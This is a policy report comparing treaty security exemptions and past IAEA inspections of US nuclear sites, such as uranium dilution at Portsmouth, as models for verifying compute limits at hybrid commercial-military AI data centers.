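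The United States alone decides what its national-security exemptions cover. Ambassador Kenneth Brill told the IAEA in a 2002 letter that such decisions were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party". Linton Brooks, then the head of NNSA, told the committee that the IAEA had no right to challenge them. Under international law, states are still expected to use such clauses in good faith, as the International Court of Justice held in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France. But bad faith would be hard to prove because the United States does not have to give reasons.

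Within the US government, the department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision. The department that controls the land would often be closely involved. When the IAEA asks to visit a location associated with a federal agency, that agency manages the visit, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants. If an AI agreement followed the same practice, the Energy Department would probably manage a visit to Portsmouth, and the Army a visit to Fort Bliss.

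Under the 2006 law that put the Protocol into effect, the President must send Congress a list of the places he intends to declare at least 60 days before he declares them, and explain each addition or removal. But the reporting sections in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* do not require him to explain why he never listed a place.

### How American rules widen the exclusion

The 2006 law ties the exclusion more closely to where a site is and who owns it. It forbids the government to declare, or let the IAEA inspect, any "current or former" Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. The law therefore requires officials to exclude sites that the Protocol only permits them to exclude. A separate clause protects classified information wherever it is.

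The words "current or former" could matter at Portsmouth and Paducah, whose enrichment plants have closed. The law still requires direct national security significance, so a closed plant with nothing sensitive left would not qualify on its history alone. Brill's letter was broader on environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of nuclear material. The United States would refuse to let inspectors take samples at "any current or former nuclear weapon production complex site", a criterion based almost entirely on location. A similar rule for AI inspections could cover a company that arrived decades after the weapons work had stopped.

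The Defense Department has interpreted the exclusion even more broadly. Its instructions to staff, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), cover land and buildings that the department owns, leases or simply uses, as well as programs it funds. Each must have a connection with national security or homeland defense, but that includes "infrastructure support". A private power plant at Edwards Air Force Base that had to offer electricity to the base during an outage might qualify, even if the data center beside it had only commercial customers.

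The instructions also favor exclusion when officials are unsure:

- If officials lack the information to judge a place, they exclude it until they have that information.
- They may exclude a place outside military property if visiting it could give inspectors access to a defense site nearby.
- If operations or threats change, they may withdraw a place that the United States has already declared, either for a set period or indefinitely.
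- If agencies disagree during a visit and time runs out, the military members of the host team apply the exclusion until the agencies settle the matter.

The exclusion can also cover privately owned sites. Under the Defense Department's purchasing rules, called DFARS, when a contractor must report nuclear-related work under the Protocol, the military program manager either assesses whether and how the IAEA could have access or asks in writing for an exclusion at the contractor's location. A company that rented computing to the Army from its own land could presumably receive the same treatment under an AI agreement modeled on the Protocol.

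### Managed access under the Protocol

Article 1.c lets the United States give inspectors partial access to a site, called managed access, to protect activities, places and information of direct national security significance. Article 7 separately protects trade secrets, safety and information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Every country with an Additional Protocol has the Article 7 right, but countries without nuclear weapons lack the Article 1.c right.

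The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gave an example that resembles a hybrid site. If an installation did both unclassified civil nuclear work and national-security work, the United States could show inspectors the civil work and protect the rest. The same approach would suit Fort Bliss if the Army kept its classified machines in a separate building. In a side agreement, the United States and the IAEA listed protective measures much like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the list is illustrative, so the United States can use other measures.

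The Defense Department has been less willing than the Energy Department to rely on managed access. Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, expected his department to use it only at sites the Energy Department had declared and where the military had something to protect, and to use the exclusion elsewhere. The 2019 instructions call for managed access as far as possible during any visit but rule out declaring any of the Defense Department's own activities.

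Even an open site needs security assessments and other preparation, which the Energy Department estimated in 2004 would cost about $220,000 per site. The 2006 law requires the government to repeat such assessments at least every five years, and US officials must accompany inspectors at all times. The law bars inspectors from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. China is not on that list, but the United States can reject any individual inspector the IAEA proposes.

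If an AI agreement copied Article 1, a purely commercial tenant should be open to inspection under the clause's ordinary meaning. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite the opening of President Trump's 2025 order and argue that frontier models themselves have direct national security significance. A tenant on a military base would be easier to exempt from inspection than one at Portsmouth, because the Defense Department's rules cover its land so broadly.

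If a tenant has a classified hall, the government could close that hall to inspectors and use managed access for the rest of the building. It might close the whole building if it thought inspectors could learn too much from the shared wiring or cooling. At Los Alamos, the classified Mission supercomputer would clearly be exempt. The Vision supercomputer does unclassified work, but it belongs to a weapons laboratory, so officials could treat its location as associated with weapons work.

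### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent exclusion. Under Article IX, a member may request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory, including military bases and weapons laboratories. The host must let the inspectors in, but it may protect "sensitive installations" and confidential information unrelated to the convention.

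Under the convention's detailed inspection rules, the host can manage access on national-security grounds but cannot refuse it. The host may take measures "necessary to protect national security", but it must allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. It may not use these protections to hide a violation. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, the United States can also keep inspectors out altogether.

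The host and the inspectors negotiate the extent of access, and the inspectors must describe in their report how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council, a group of member states that supervises the convention, then considers whether a violation has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. A host that used its rights to restrict access too broadly would have to defend itself before these other governments.

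American law restricts inspections more than the convention does. Congress passed an implementing act in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate consented to the treaty. Section 307 of the act lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. He needs to find only a possible threat, though the U.S. Code requires him to act consistently with the goal of eliminating chemical weapons.

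The power to refuse an inspection depends on the inspection's likely effect, not on the kind of place, owner or activity, so it could cover a private factory as well as an Army depot. The same act bars courts from reviewing the President's objections to individual inspectors. Section 307 has no similar bar, but American judges usually defer to presidents on such questions. Other treaty members could still treat a refusal as a breach, because a country cannot normally use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

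A private tenant has much less freedom to refuse than the President. The act makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry to an authorized inspection. If an owner withholds consent to a routine inspection, the government can seek an administrative warrant, which the U.S. Code requires a judge to issue promptly once officials show that the request meets the legal conditions. The Senate set a higher standard for challenge inspections of private property, requiring a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The government needs no such warrant for its own buildings. If an AI agreement followed this model, the Constitution could give Carlyle's commercial halls a protection that the Army's classified hall lacked.

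The act also lets the United States negotiate facility agreements that specify how inspections of a particular plant will work, which is useful for mixed sites. Under the U.S. Code, these agreements list the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may not examine. A similar agreement for Fort Bliss could reduce disputes at the gate by marking the classified hall on a plan before inspectors arrived. It would need regular updates if the Army moved its work between halls.

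Inspectors could enter all three kinds of site under the convention's rules. They would see most of a commercial campus, with protection for trade secrets. They would see less at a site with a classified hall or at a weapons laboratory, and the host would have to offer other evidence about what they could not see. The President could refuse all three visits under Section 307. Members have been so reluctant to request challenge inspections that nobody knows how a president would use this power against one.

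### The European Union's AI Act

The national-security exemption in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is one of the clearest examples of an activity-based rule for AI. The Act is a product-safety law that mostly regulates AI that companies sell or use in the EU, and it gives European officials no right to enter a data center in the United States.

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor can qualify. It does not cover an army's civilian uses of AI, such as running a public museum. It also does not depend on who owns the land, so hosting a commercial chatbot on a military base does not make the chatbot exempt.

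Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the exemption works when military and civilian uses mix. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but is not itself binding. If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the act covers that use. The act also covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes, although the military's own use of it remains exempt. At Los Alamos, for example, weapons scientists' use of an OpenAI model on a classified network would be outside the act, but OpenAI would still have to comply when it offered the same model to European customers.

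The act's security exemption refers only to "AI systems", whereas the research exemption in the same part of the act refers to both systems and models. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are in a separate chapter. It is therefore uncertain how far the security exemption covers a model before someone builds it into a product. The act also generally exempts research and development done before a system or model reaches the market.

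Companies and agencies first judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exclusion from the EU's AI Act, but regulators can disagree. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) acknowledge that the EU's highest court has the final say on what the act means. The guidelines favor a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal-law journal eucrim. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but in a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the court held that a government could not escape EU law simply by citing national security.

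An AI agreement with the same wording would leave a commercial tenant open to inspection and exempt a weapons laboratory's machine as long as it was used only for military or national-security work. A classified hall would be harder to place, because the wording refers to "AI systems" while inspectors visit buildings and machines. If negotiators applied the word "exclusively" to a whole campus, a single commercial customer there would open the Army's hall to inspection. A hall could move in and out of the exemption several times a day if they applied it to each computing job. Applying it to separately metered halls seems more practical, but the host would still have to prove what each hall was used for.

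### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, though signing alone does not make a country a party.

Article 3 contains two security exemptions. A country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters of national defense fall outside the convention altogether. Both exemptions depend on the subject of the work, not on who owns the land or the machines. The phrase "related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively". If a company trained one model for both the Army and the public, a government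 could plausibly call the training related to national security, even if most of its users were civilians.

The convention does not specify who decides whether an activity qualifies for the exemption, so in practice each government would decide first. Other members could dispute the decision, but the convention provides only for negotiation or another peaceful method that the parties to the dispute agree on. It requires governments to report on their compliance and maintain domestic oversight, but it does not create an international inspectorate.

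The security exemptions in Article 3 may matter less for frontier training than the same article's research exemption. The convention generally does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's training at Portsmouth could therefore fall largely outside the convention even without a security exemption. Governments also have considerable freedom in how they address the risks from private companies. An AI agreement about training would have to drop the research exemption, or developers with no military connection could use it to avoid the agreement's rules.

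### The three cases compared

The table shows how each security exemption would apply to three kinds of site if negotiators copied it into an AI agreement with inspections. It omits the research exemptions in the two European texts.

| Question | US Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | US act on the convention | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it attach to? | An activity, plus associated places and information; US rules add ownership | Sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty | Any facility where an inspection may threaten security | The exclusive purpose of an AI system | Activities related to national security; defense matters |
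| Who decides? | The affected US department | The host, in negotiation with inspectors | The President | The company or agency first, then regulators and courts | Each government, in practice |
| Can others challenge it? | The IAEA cannot | Yes, through the Executive Council | Other members could allege a breach; US courts would probably defer | Yes, through regulators and courts | Only by negotiation or another agreed method |
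| Purely commercial tenant | Open on the ordinary meaning; easier to exclude on a base | Open, with trade secrets protected | The President could refuse | Open | Open, unless the government ties the work to security |
| Tenant with a classified hall | Hall closed; the rest under managed access or closed | Managed access to both parts | The President could refuse the whole site | Hall exempt if its use is exclusively military; the rest open | Hall exempt; the rest probably open |
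| Weapons laboratory's machine | Closed if classified; officials could also close an unclassified one | Managed access | The President could refuse | Exempt if used only for military or security work | Exempt for defense or security work |

None of these texts exempts a purely commercial tenant merely because it rents federal land. To exempt one, the government would have to find a sensitive activity nearby, treat the company's own AI as a security matter, or rely on a power as broad as Section 307. Under the Additional Protocol and Section 307, it could make that decision largely on its own.

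### Whether a self-judging exemption empties a treaty

An exemption is self-judging if the state that benefits from it decides when it applies. Critics could fairly object that the Additional Protocol's exclusion leaves very little of the American commitment, because if the United States can close a site to inspectors without giving a reason, it has in effect promised to admit them only where it wants to.

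Supporters of such clauses can reply that the United States would not have accepted the Protocol without one. In the 1990s several countries with large nuclear industries, including Germany, Japan and Canada, resisted stronger inspection rules because the rules would not apply to the United States. President Clinton overcame this resistance by promising to apply the new measures as fully as possible, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. American negotiators made US participation conditional on a national-security exclusion.

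In his letter asking the Senate to consent to the Protocol, President George W. Bush based his confidence in it partly on "our right to invoke the national security exclusion" (The White House, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2002). The Armed Services Committee, which oversees the nuclear-weapons complex, found that the exclusion and managed access adequately addressed its security concerns. The Foreign Relations Committee then approved the resolution of consent by 19 votes to 0. The committee wanted the President to certify that rules for using the exclusion would be ready on time, and it required the government to follow the principles in Brill's letter. The Protocol came into force in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

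The Senate seems very unlikely to have approved a Protocol without the exclusion, since so much of the support rested on it, though this record doesn't prove that. Brooks told senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption", meaning that awkwardness alone would not justify using it. Under the older safeguards agreement, the United States had already offered the IAEA a list of roughly 245 commercial and government facilities, though none were under the Defense Department's jurisdiction.

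The reply is weaker for an AI agreement, because the Protocol had a different purpose in the United States. Everyone already knew the country had nuclear weapons and secret nuclear sites. By accepting inspections of civilian plants, it hoped to persuade other countries to accept them too and to help the IAEA improve its methods. The government told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the aim was not to check whether the American declaration was complete. The Protocol could therefore serve its purpose even if the United States left many places out of its declaration.

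An agreement that limited frontier training would need a complete list of data centers. If the United States could omit Portsmouth without explanation, Chinese officials would learn little from visiting every other American data center, and China would presumably claim the same right for its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model, because its members also have to show that they are not hiding a forbidden activity. The convention lets hosts protect secrets but requires them to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. Congress nevertheless passed a law allowing the President to refuse inspections, so negotiators of an AI agreement would need to address the implementing legislation as well as the treaty text.

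## International inspectors at American nuclear-weapons sites

International inspectors have worked at three of the five Energy Department sites the government has offered for AI data centers. At Oak Ridge and Savannah River, the IAEA checked stores of uranium and plutonium that the weapons program no longer needed. At Portsmouth, it watched a contractor dilute weapons uranium into reactor fuel. The United States invited the inspectors each time, under arrangements that go back to an offer it made in 1967.

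### The 1967 offer and the list of eligible plants

Several industrial countries without nuclear weapons hesitated to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s because of its inspections. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 that the United States would not ask any country to accept inspections that the United States would not accept itself, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. He offered to open US nuclear activities to the IAEA, with an exclusion for national security. The 1977 agreement, which took effect in 1980, repeated that exclusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the agreement's purpose as showing other countries that IAEA inspections won't put their nuclear plants at an economic disadvantage.

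In 1962, before Johnson's offer, the IAEA inspected three research reactors and a power reactor in the United States to test its procedures. Other nuclear-weapon states later made offers of their own. The IAEA Bulletin (1988) listed agreements with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and China signed one later that year.

Under the American agreement, the government gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The government can add or remove plants as it sees fit, and the Secretary of State sends updated lists to Congress for review. Once the IAEA selects a plant, American officials have 45 days to supply a detailed description of its design, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). The IAEA may then send inspectors or just collect the plant's accounts of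 its nuclear material.

The IAEA has inspected only a small share of the American plants on its list of eligible sites. White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* counted about 300 eligible plants in 2017, 29 of them under the Energy Department. The IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, but at only about 20 plants. The first 209 inspections, up to 1990, covered six nuclear power stations, six fuel factories, a storage site and a centrifuge plant. By 2017 the IAEA was regularly visiting just one Energy Department site. It probably had little reason to do more, since the United States could make weapons without diverting anything from a civilian plant. By contrast, inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would want to visit most of the large data-center campuses on their list.

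### Inspecting a centrifuge plant without learning its secrets

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5%, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or weapons uranium, depending largely on how its pipes connect the centrifuges. Inspectors therefore need to see the pipes, which are next to centrifuges that the host wants to hide.

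Governments disagreed for more than a decade about access to centrifuge halls, according to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. In the early 1980s the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia agreed on a common method with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. In an interview published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the IAEA's negotiators recalled looking for a "palatable" approach. Even close partners had trouble agreeing. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in a joint enrichment program, would make a separate deal over the program's plant at Almelo.

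The Energy Department was then planning a large centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, which American specialists used as their example. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, procedures and goals to ten for closer study. In the most open arrangement, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the process buildings. In the most restrictive, inspectors would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed detector from point to point, with some means of confirming that they had taken it to the right places. Gordon and colleagues warned that this might not be feasible.

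The six governments settled on limited access for inspectors. Durst and colleagues describe how it works. Inspectors visit the centrifuge halls unannounced, typically 4 to 14 times a year, and ask to be inside within two hours. They look for unreported equipment and changes to the pipes, measure radiation to check whether the uranium inside is highly enriched, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of it. They do not examine the centrifuges' rotors, bearings or other internal parts. They compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed. A host can also use managed access, but if it conceals too much, the inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion.

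The Energy Department canceled the Portsmouth centrifuge plant in 1985. The IAEA had selected it for inspection, and it was presumably the centrifuge plant in White-Horton and Lane's count. The IAEA later chose a commercial centrifuge plant in New Mexico owned by the European company Urenco. It inspected that plant once in 2014 and once in 2015, far less often than is usual for such plants. Even so, the visits show that international inspectors can enter a working, privately owned American plant with sensitive technology.

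### Surplus material in guarded vaults

In September 1993 President Clinton offered to let the IAEA inspect nuclear material that the American military no longer needed. In *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, Shea (1993) noted that no nuclear-weapon state had a specific obligation to put its surplus military stocks under international control, but thought that doing so could build confidence.

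Inspectors first examined surplus uranium in September 1994 at Oak Ridge's Y-12, which is still a working weapons plant. That December, they first examined surplus plutonium at Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington state. Rocky Flats, a former warhead-parts plant near Denver, was next, according to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards*, a paper from the time. The United States opened specific storage vaults at these sites and kept the rest closed.

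It used the same approach at a private plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, where BWXT makes nuclear fuel for the Navy. The IAEA could inspect surplus uranium there without gaining access to the naval work. This is one of the closest precedents for a data center with both a classified hall and commercial ones. But a vault of surplus uranium is easier to separate from its surroundings than a data hall that shares networks, power and cooling with other halls.

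The IAEA generally inspected the surplus material once a month in the mid-2000s, and the United States reimbursed its expenses, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. By 2017 the agency had carried out more than 600 inspections at five Energy Department facilities. White-Horton and Lane describe how access ended at most of the sites.

| Site | Surplus material | Last known activity | Why access ended |
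|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium | Last material left in December 2002 | Plutonium moved to Savannah River; site closed |
| BWXT plant, Lynchburg, Virginia | Highly enriched uranium | Dilution finished in June 2006 | The company had diluted all 50 tonnes |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | Last inspection in September 2007 | Plutonium moved to Savannah River |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Highly enriched uranium | Last inspection in April 2009 | Unclear; the IAEA stopped selecting the site |
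| K-Area, Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium, including material from Hanford and Rocky Flats | Monthly inspections in 2017; IAEA requirements still applied in 2023 | Access had not ended |

Inspectors visited K-Area on a monthly schedule. The American mission in Vienna sent the dates and inspectors' names to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which alerted the site and checked that each inspector had the necessary approval. The laboratory's database also allowed for remote inspections.

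The government is now diluting the K-Area plutonium and sending it to an underground repository in New Mexico. Savannah River National Laboratory (2024) was helping to make sure this work met IAEA requirements. Once all the plutonium is gone, K-Area will presumably have nothing left for the IAEA to inspect. Until then, the reservation where Amentum plans to build a data center has staff who know how to receive international inspectors.

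### Diluting weapons uranium at Portsmouth

Portsmouth began making highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons in 1954 and later also supplied submarines and research reactors. The high-enrichment part of the plant shut down in 1991, according to EECAP's *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. That left the site with 13.2 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which its operator began to dilute.

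In April 1996 the United States added Portsmouth to the eligible list and proposed that the IAEA test whether it could verify the dilution. The two sides held most of their technical meetings in 1997, while the plant kept diluting uranium. By the time inspections began on December 1, 1997, nearly three quarters of the uranium had been diluted without any international check, and only 3.7 tonnes remained. The Department of Energy's *International Agency Inspects U.S. Uranium Facility; Marks Nuclear Nonproliferation Milestone* (1997) announced the start of the inspections.

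Workers attached cylinders of highly enriched uranium to nine feed stations. The uranium flowed as a gas through about 240 meters of pipe into a stream of low-enriched uranium. At most about 80 kilograms a day entered this stream of 39,000 kilograms, raising its enrichment by only about 1% of its existing level. The plant also had no instrument to measure the flow of the larger stream directly. The IAEA therefore could not check the dilution by comparing everything that went in with everything that came out.

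It relied on several overlapping checks, which Aronson and Gordon (2000), in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*, describe in detail:

- Scales under the cylinders sent their readings to a sealed IAEA computer every ten seconds.
- Two sealed cameras watched the feed stations. Movement or a sudden change in weight made them record.
- Inspectors put two seals on each of 30 closed valves, so that the uranium could reach only the declared blending point.
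- Plant staff reported each connection and disconnection of a cylinder to a sealed "mailbox" computer.
- Inspectors came at short notice to compare these records with the cylinders in front of them.

The mailbox prevented the plant from adjusting its figures after learning that inspectors were coming. A supervisor typed each report on a separate computer and copied it to the mailbox on a floppy disk. The mailbox had no keyboard attached, and only inspectors could unseal the port and connect one. The plant also had to leave each cylinder in place for 18 to 186 hours, depending on its size and contents, so that visiting inspectors would have something to check. Inspectors could ask the plant to reweigh up to four of the nine cylinders. The plant could not predict which ones they would choose, so if the figures for those cylinders were correct, the others probably were too.

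The IAEA made nine visits in about ten months. It first checked the plant's design, then carried out two scheduled inspections, five at short notice and a final one in October 1998. Inspectors could arrive at any time, including weekends and holidays. They expected to get in within about an hour during the working day and three hours at other times.

Most of the feed pipe ran inside heated enclosures, which made it difficult for inspectors to see, so on each visit they could check it at five randomly chosen places. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the IAEA would not determine the uranium's origin and so could not confirm that any of it came from dismantled warheads.

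The inspectors did, however, have access to classified data. The United States classified the cylinder data as Confidential, its lowest classification level, and would not let the plant fax them to the IAEA, which was one reason for having the mailbox. Inspectors downloaded the data at the plant and analyzed them there on a laptop.

Verification ran into several problems. The radiation detectors could not withstand the heat of the pipes for long, so the IAEA sent gas samples to Vienna for analysis instead. Production staff made many errors because they had to enter data around the clock. The IAEA and the plant used the plant's operating logs to resolve the discrepancies for all but one cylinder. Near the end, the plant's data-entry computer failed, and staff could not report the last two cylinders through the mailbox. The IAEA still concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted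 3.7 tonnes.

In 1997 the IAEA estimated that adapting the mailbox system would cost about $65,000, excluding inspectors' time and the cameras, scales and seals. The United States had offered to pay at least the IAEA's extra costs. The inspections ended because the plant ran out of surplus uranium to dilute.

### An outside regulator on leased land

Portsmouth in the 1990s was also a hybrid site, much like the planned data centers. The Energy Department owned the land and the plant. From July 1993 it leased the enrichment facilities to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which sold reactor fuel to power companies and hired a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin to run the machinery. USEC also leased the Paducah plant. The government owned USEC until private investors bought it in July 1998, the same month the dilution ended.

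Congress put both plants under the NRC, which was independent of the landlord and the tenant. The commission certified that the plants met its rules on safety, security, environmental protection and control of nuclear material, and reported to Congress on their performance. It had to consult the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, and both commented on a draft of its report (NRC, 1998). The report covered only the areas the commission regulated, so oversight could differ between two parts of the same site.

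That report covers October 1997 to September 1998, almost the same period as the IAEA's work at Portsmouth. The inspections succeeded even though the plant had a federal landlord, a corporate tenant, a contractor, a domestic regulator and international inspectors. Aronson and Gordon give much of the credit to individual staff at the plant, who resolved most of the errors with their logs and explanations. At an AI campus, SB Energy or OpenAI would need to provide similar help, and the government might not get it merely by ordering them to admit inspectors.

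Foreign officials have also been inside Paducah. While the plant was running, Oak Ridge engineers demonstrated a uranium-flow monitor there to a Russian delegation. The United States was willing to do this because it wanted access to Russian plants that were diluting weapons uranium, to install the same equipment.

The NRC's role changed as the enrichment business shrank. By 2008 USEC had stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth and was due to return some of its leased buildings to the Energy Department, according to the NRC. The commission terminated the old plant's certificate in October 2011 but continued to regulate centrifuge work on the reservation, where USEC had applied in 2003 for a license to run a demonstration plant. The company, now called Centrus, later received permission to operate the small centrifuge plant that will be next to OpenAI's site, according to the WISE Uranium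 Project's *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*.

No regulator has similar authority over the computers at Portsmouth or Paducah. The NRC's authority came from laws about nuclear plants, so it didn't depend on the terms of the Energy Department's lease. Congress could pass a law letting a federal agency inspect accelerators and computing records on leased land. International inspectors would then have an American counterpart that already knew the site and could help them check the site's declarations.

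### How well the precedents fit AI data centers

The United States chose which plants to offer and could withdraw any of them, but it does not seem to have used that right to stop an embarrassing inspection. At Rocky Flats, Hanford and Lynchburg, the material had moved or no longer existed in its original form. The government removed Y-12 from the list only after the IAEA had stopped selecting it. These cases are a weak test of the right to withdraw, however, because the inspectors had little chance of catching the United States breaking a rule. If an AI developer at Portsmouth secretly exceeded a training limit with the government's approval, the government would have a strong reason to withdraw the site.

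Computing also leaves weaker physical evidence than uranium enrichment. Uranium has mass, gives off radiation and cannot be removed from a sealed pipe without breaking the pipe or its seal. Inspectors could measure a cylinder's enrichment without trusting the plant's account of it. At a data center, they could count accelerators and seal a power meter, but neither would show which model the machines had trained. A finished training run leaves the operator's records and the model. The operator could delete the records or copy the model over a network without breaking the building's seals.

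Some of the Portsmouth method would still work at AI data centers, because the IAEA did not depend on a complete account of the uranium at Portsmouth either. An AI company could deposit its job records in a sealed computer before it knew when inspectors would come. A power meter could provide a partial check on those records, as the scales did at Portsmouth. The company would also have to keep enough material from recent jobs for inspectors to examine, just as the cylinders were left connected at Portsmouth. The hardest part would be finding an independent test as direct as measuring enrichment.

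Inspectors would need continuous records more than frequent visits. At enrichment plants, the IAEA aims to detect within a month the production and diversion of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Rearranging the pipes in a centrifuge hall is conspicuous physical work, so occasional surprise visits have a reasonable chance of catching it. But a data center operator can switch accelerators to training in software. With chips no faster than those planned for the Solstice supercomputer, the full 8-gigawatt Portsmouth campus could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in less than four hours, or about 200 times between monthly visits.

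The surplus material was easy to inspect partly because nobody was using it, whereas OpenAI will want to use its accelerators all the time. If 4 million of them could earn $2 an hour each, stopping the whole campus for a three-hour inspection would cost about $24 million. The vaults at Y-12 and Hanford are therefore poor models. The dilution at Portsmouth is a better one, because the IAEA worked around a plant that was producing commercial fuel day and night. The plant still had to accept sealed valves, minimum connection times and extra paperwork.

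Secrecy may be a greater difficulty than lost time. At a centrifuge plant, the main secrets are inside the machines, while much of the evidence is in the pipes outside them. An AI data center uses machines that Nvidia sells commercially, and its secrets are in the models, data and training methods. Inspectors might need to examine some of the files containing those secrets to work out what the company had trained. The United States let the IAEA analyze classified cylinder data at Portsmouth, but those data described material it was getting rid of, whereas OpenAI's records would describe the company's most valuable product.

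## How proposed AI agreements would inspect a hybrid site

Researchers have designed AI inspections that would protect records as valuable as OpenAI's. Their proposals detail how to check what computers have done, but most contain little about government and military machines, and only one has a treaty clause written for them. None describes an inspection of a campus with both commercial and classified halls, though negotiators could design one by combining the proposed methods.

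### Government and military computing in the proposals

The strictest proposal is the complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs above 10^22, and ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, so the 10^24 limit is well below the scale of frontier training. Under this treaty, OpenAI could run existing models at Portsmouth but could not train frontier models there.

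Each country would have to declare any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Seven newer chips, each two and a half times as fast, would exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of clusters to declare, which would include the classified Mission machine at Los Alamos. Companies could keep their large data centers, but inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, with staff on site, cameras, and power and network measurements.

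Article VII of the draft allows lighter treatment of sites that are sensitive for national security, such as a military data hall, but does not exempt them. These sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues accept that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but they would still have a technical body verify that the sites were not doing banned work. If it could not, the chips would have to be switched off.

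Two other provisions would matter at a base such as Fort Bliss. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which could approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, though not the routine monitoring. The technical body would also have to pass everything it collected, unfiltered, to both governments. An Army officer deciding what a monitoring device could record would have to assume that Chinese analysts would see the results.

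*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organization RAND, sets out ways to check many possible rules and leaves the choice of rule to governments. It focuses on work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Organizations would declare the large clusters they owned or used, and what they had done with them. The paper leaves open whether a rival government or an independent body would carry out the checks. It proposes no military exemption, and one of its sample rules would restrict frontier models specialized for military purposes.

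Their definition of a cluster could still exempt a military hall. Chips belong to the same cluster only if one entity controls them, so the Army's machines at Fort Bliss might count separately from Carlyle's. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could raise the threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips. The rules would then cover the surrounding campus but not a military hall with 40,000 accelerators.

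*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes harder political conditions, in which militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses. It compares several kinds of agreement and does not propose one training limit for all of them. The researchers think countries cannot yet verify detailed rules on computing in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort.

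Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, which would make later inspections easier to accept. Some of the American leasing plans would put AI facilities near such equipment, notably at Edwards, an aircraft test base, and Savannah River, a weapons site.

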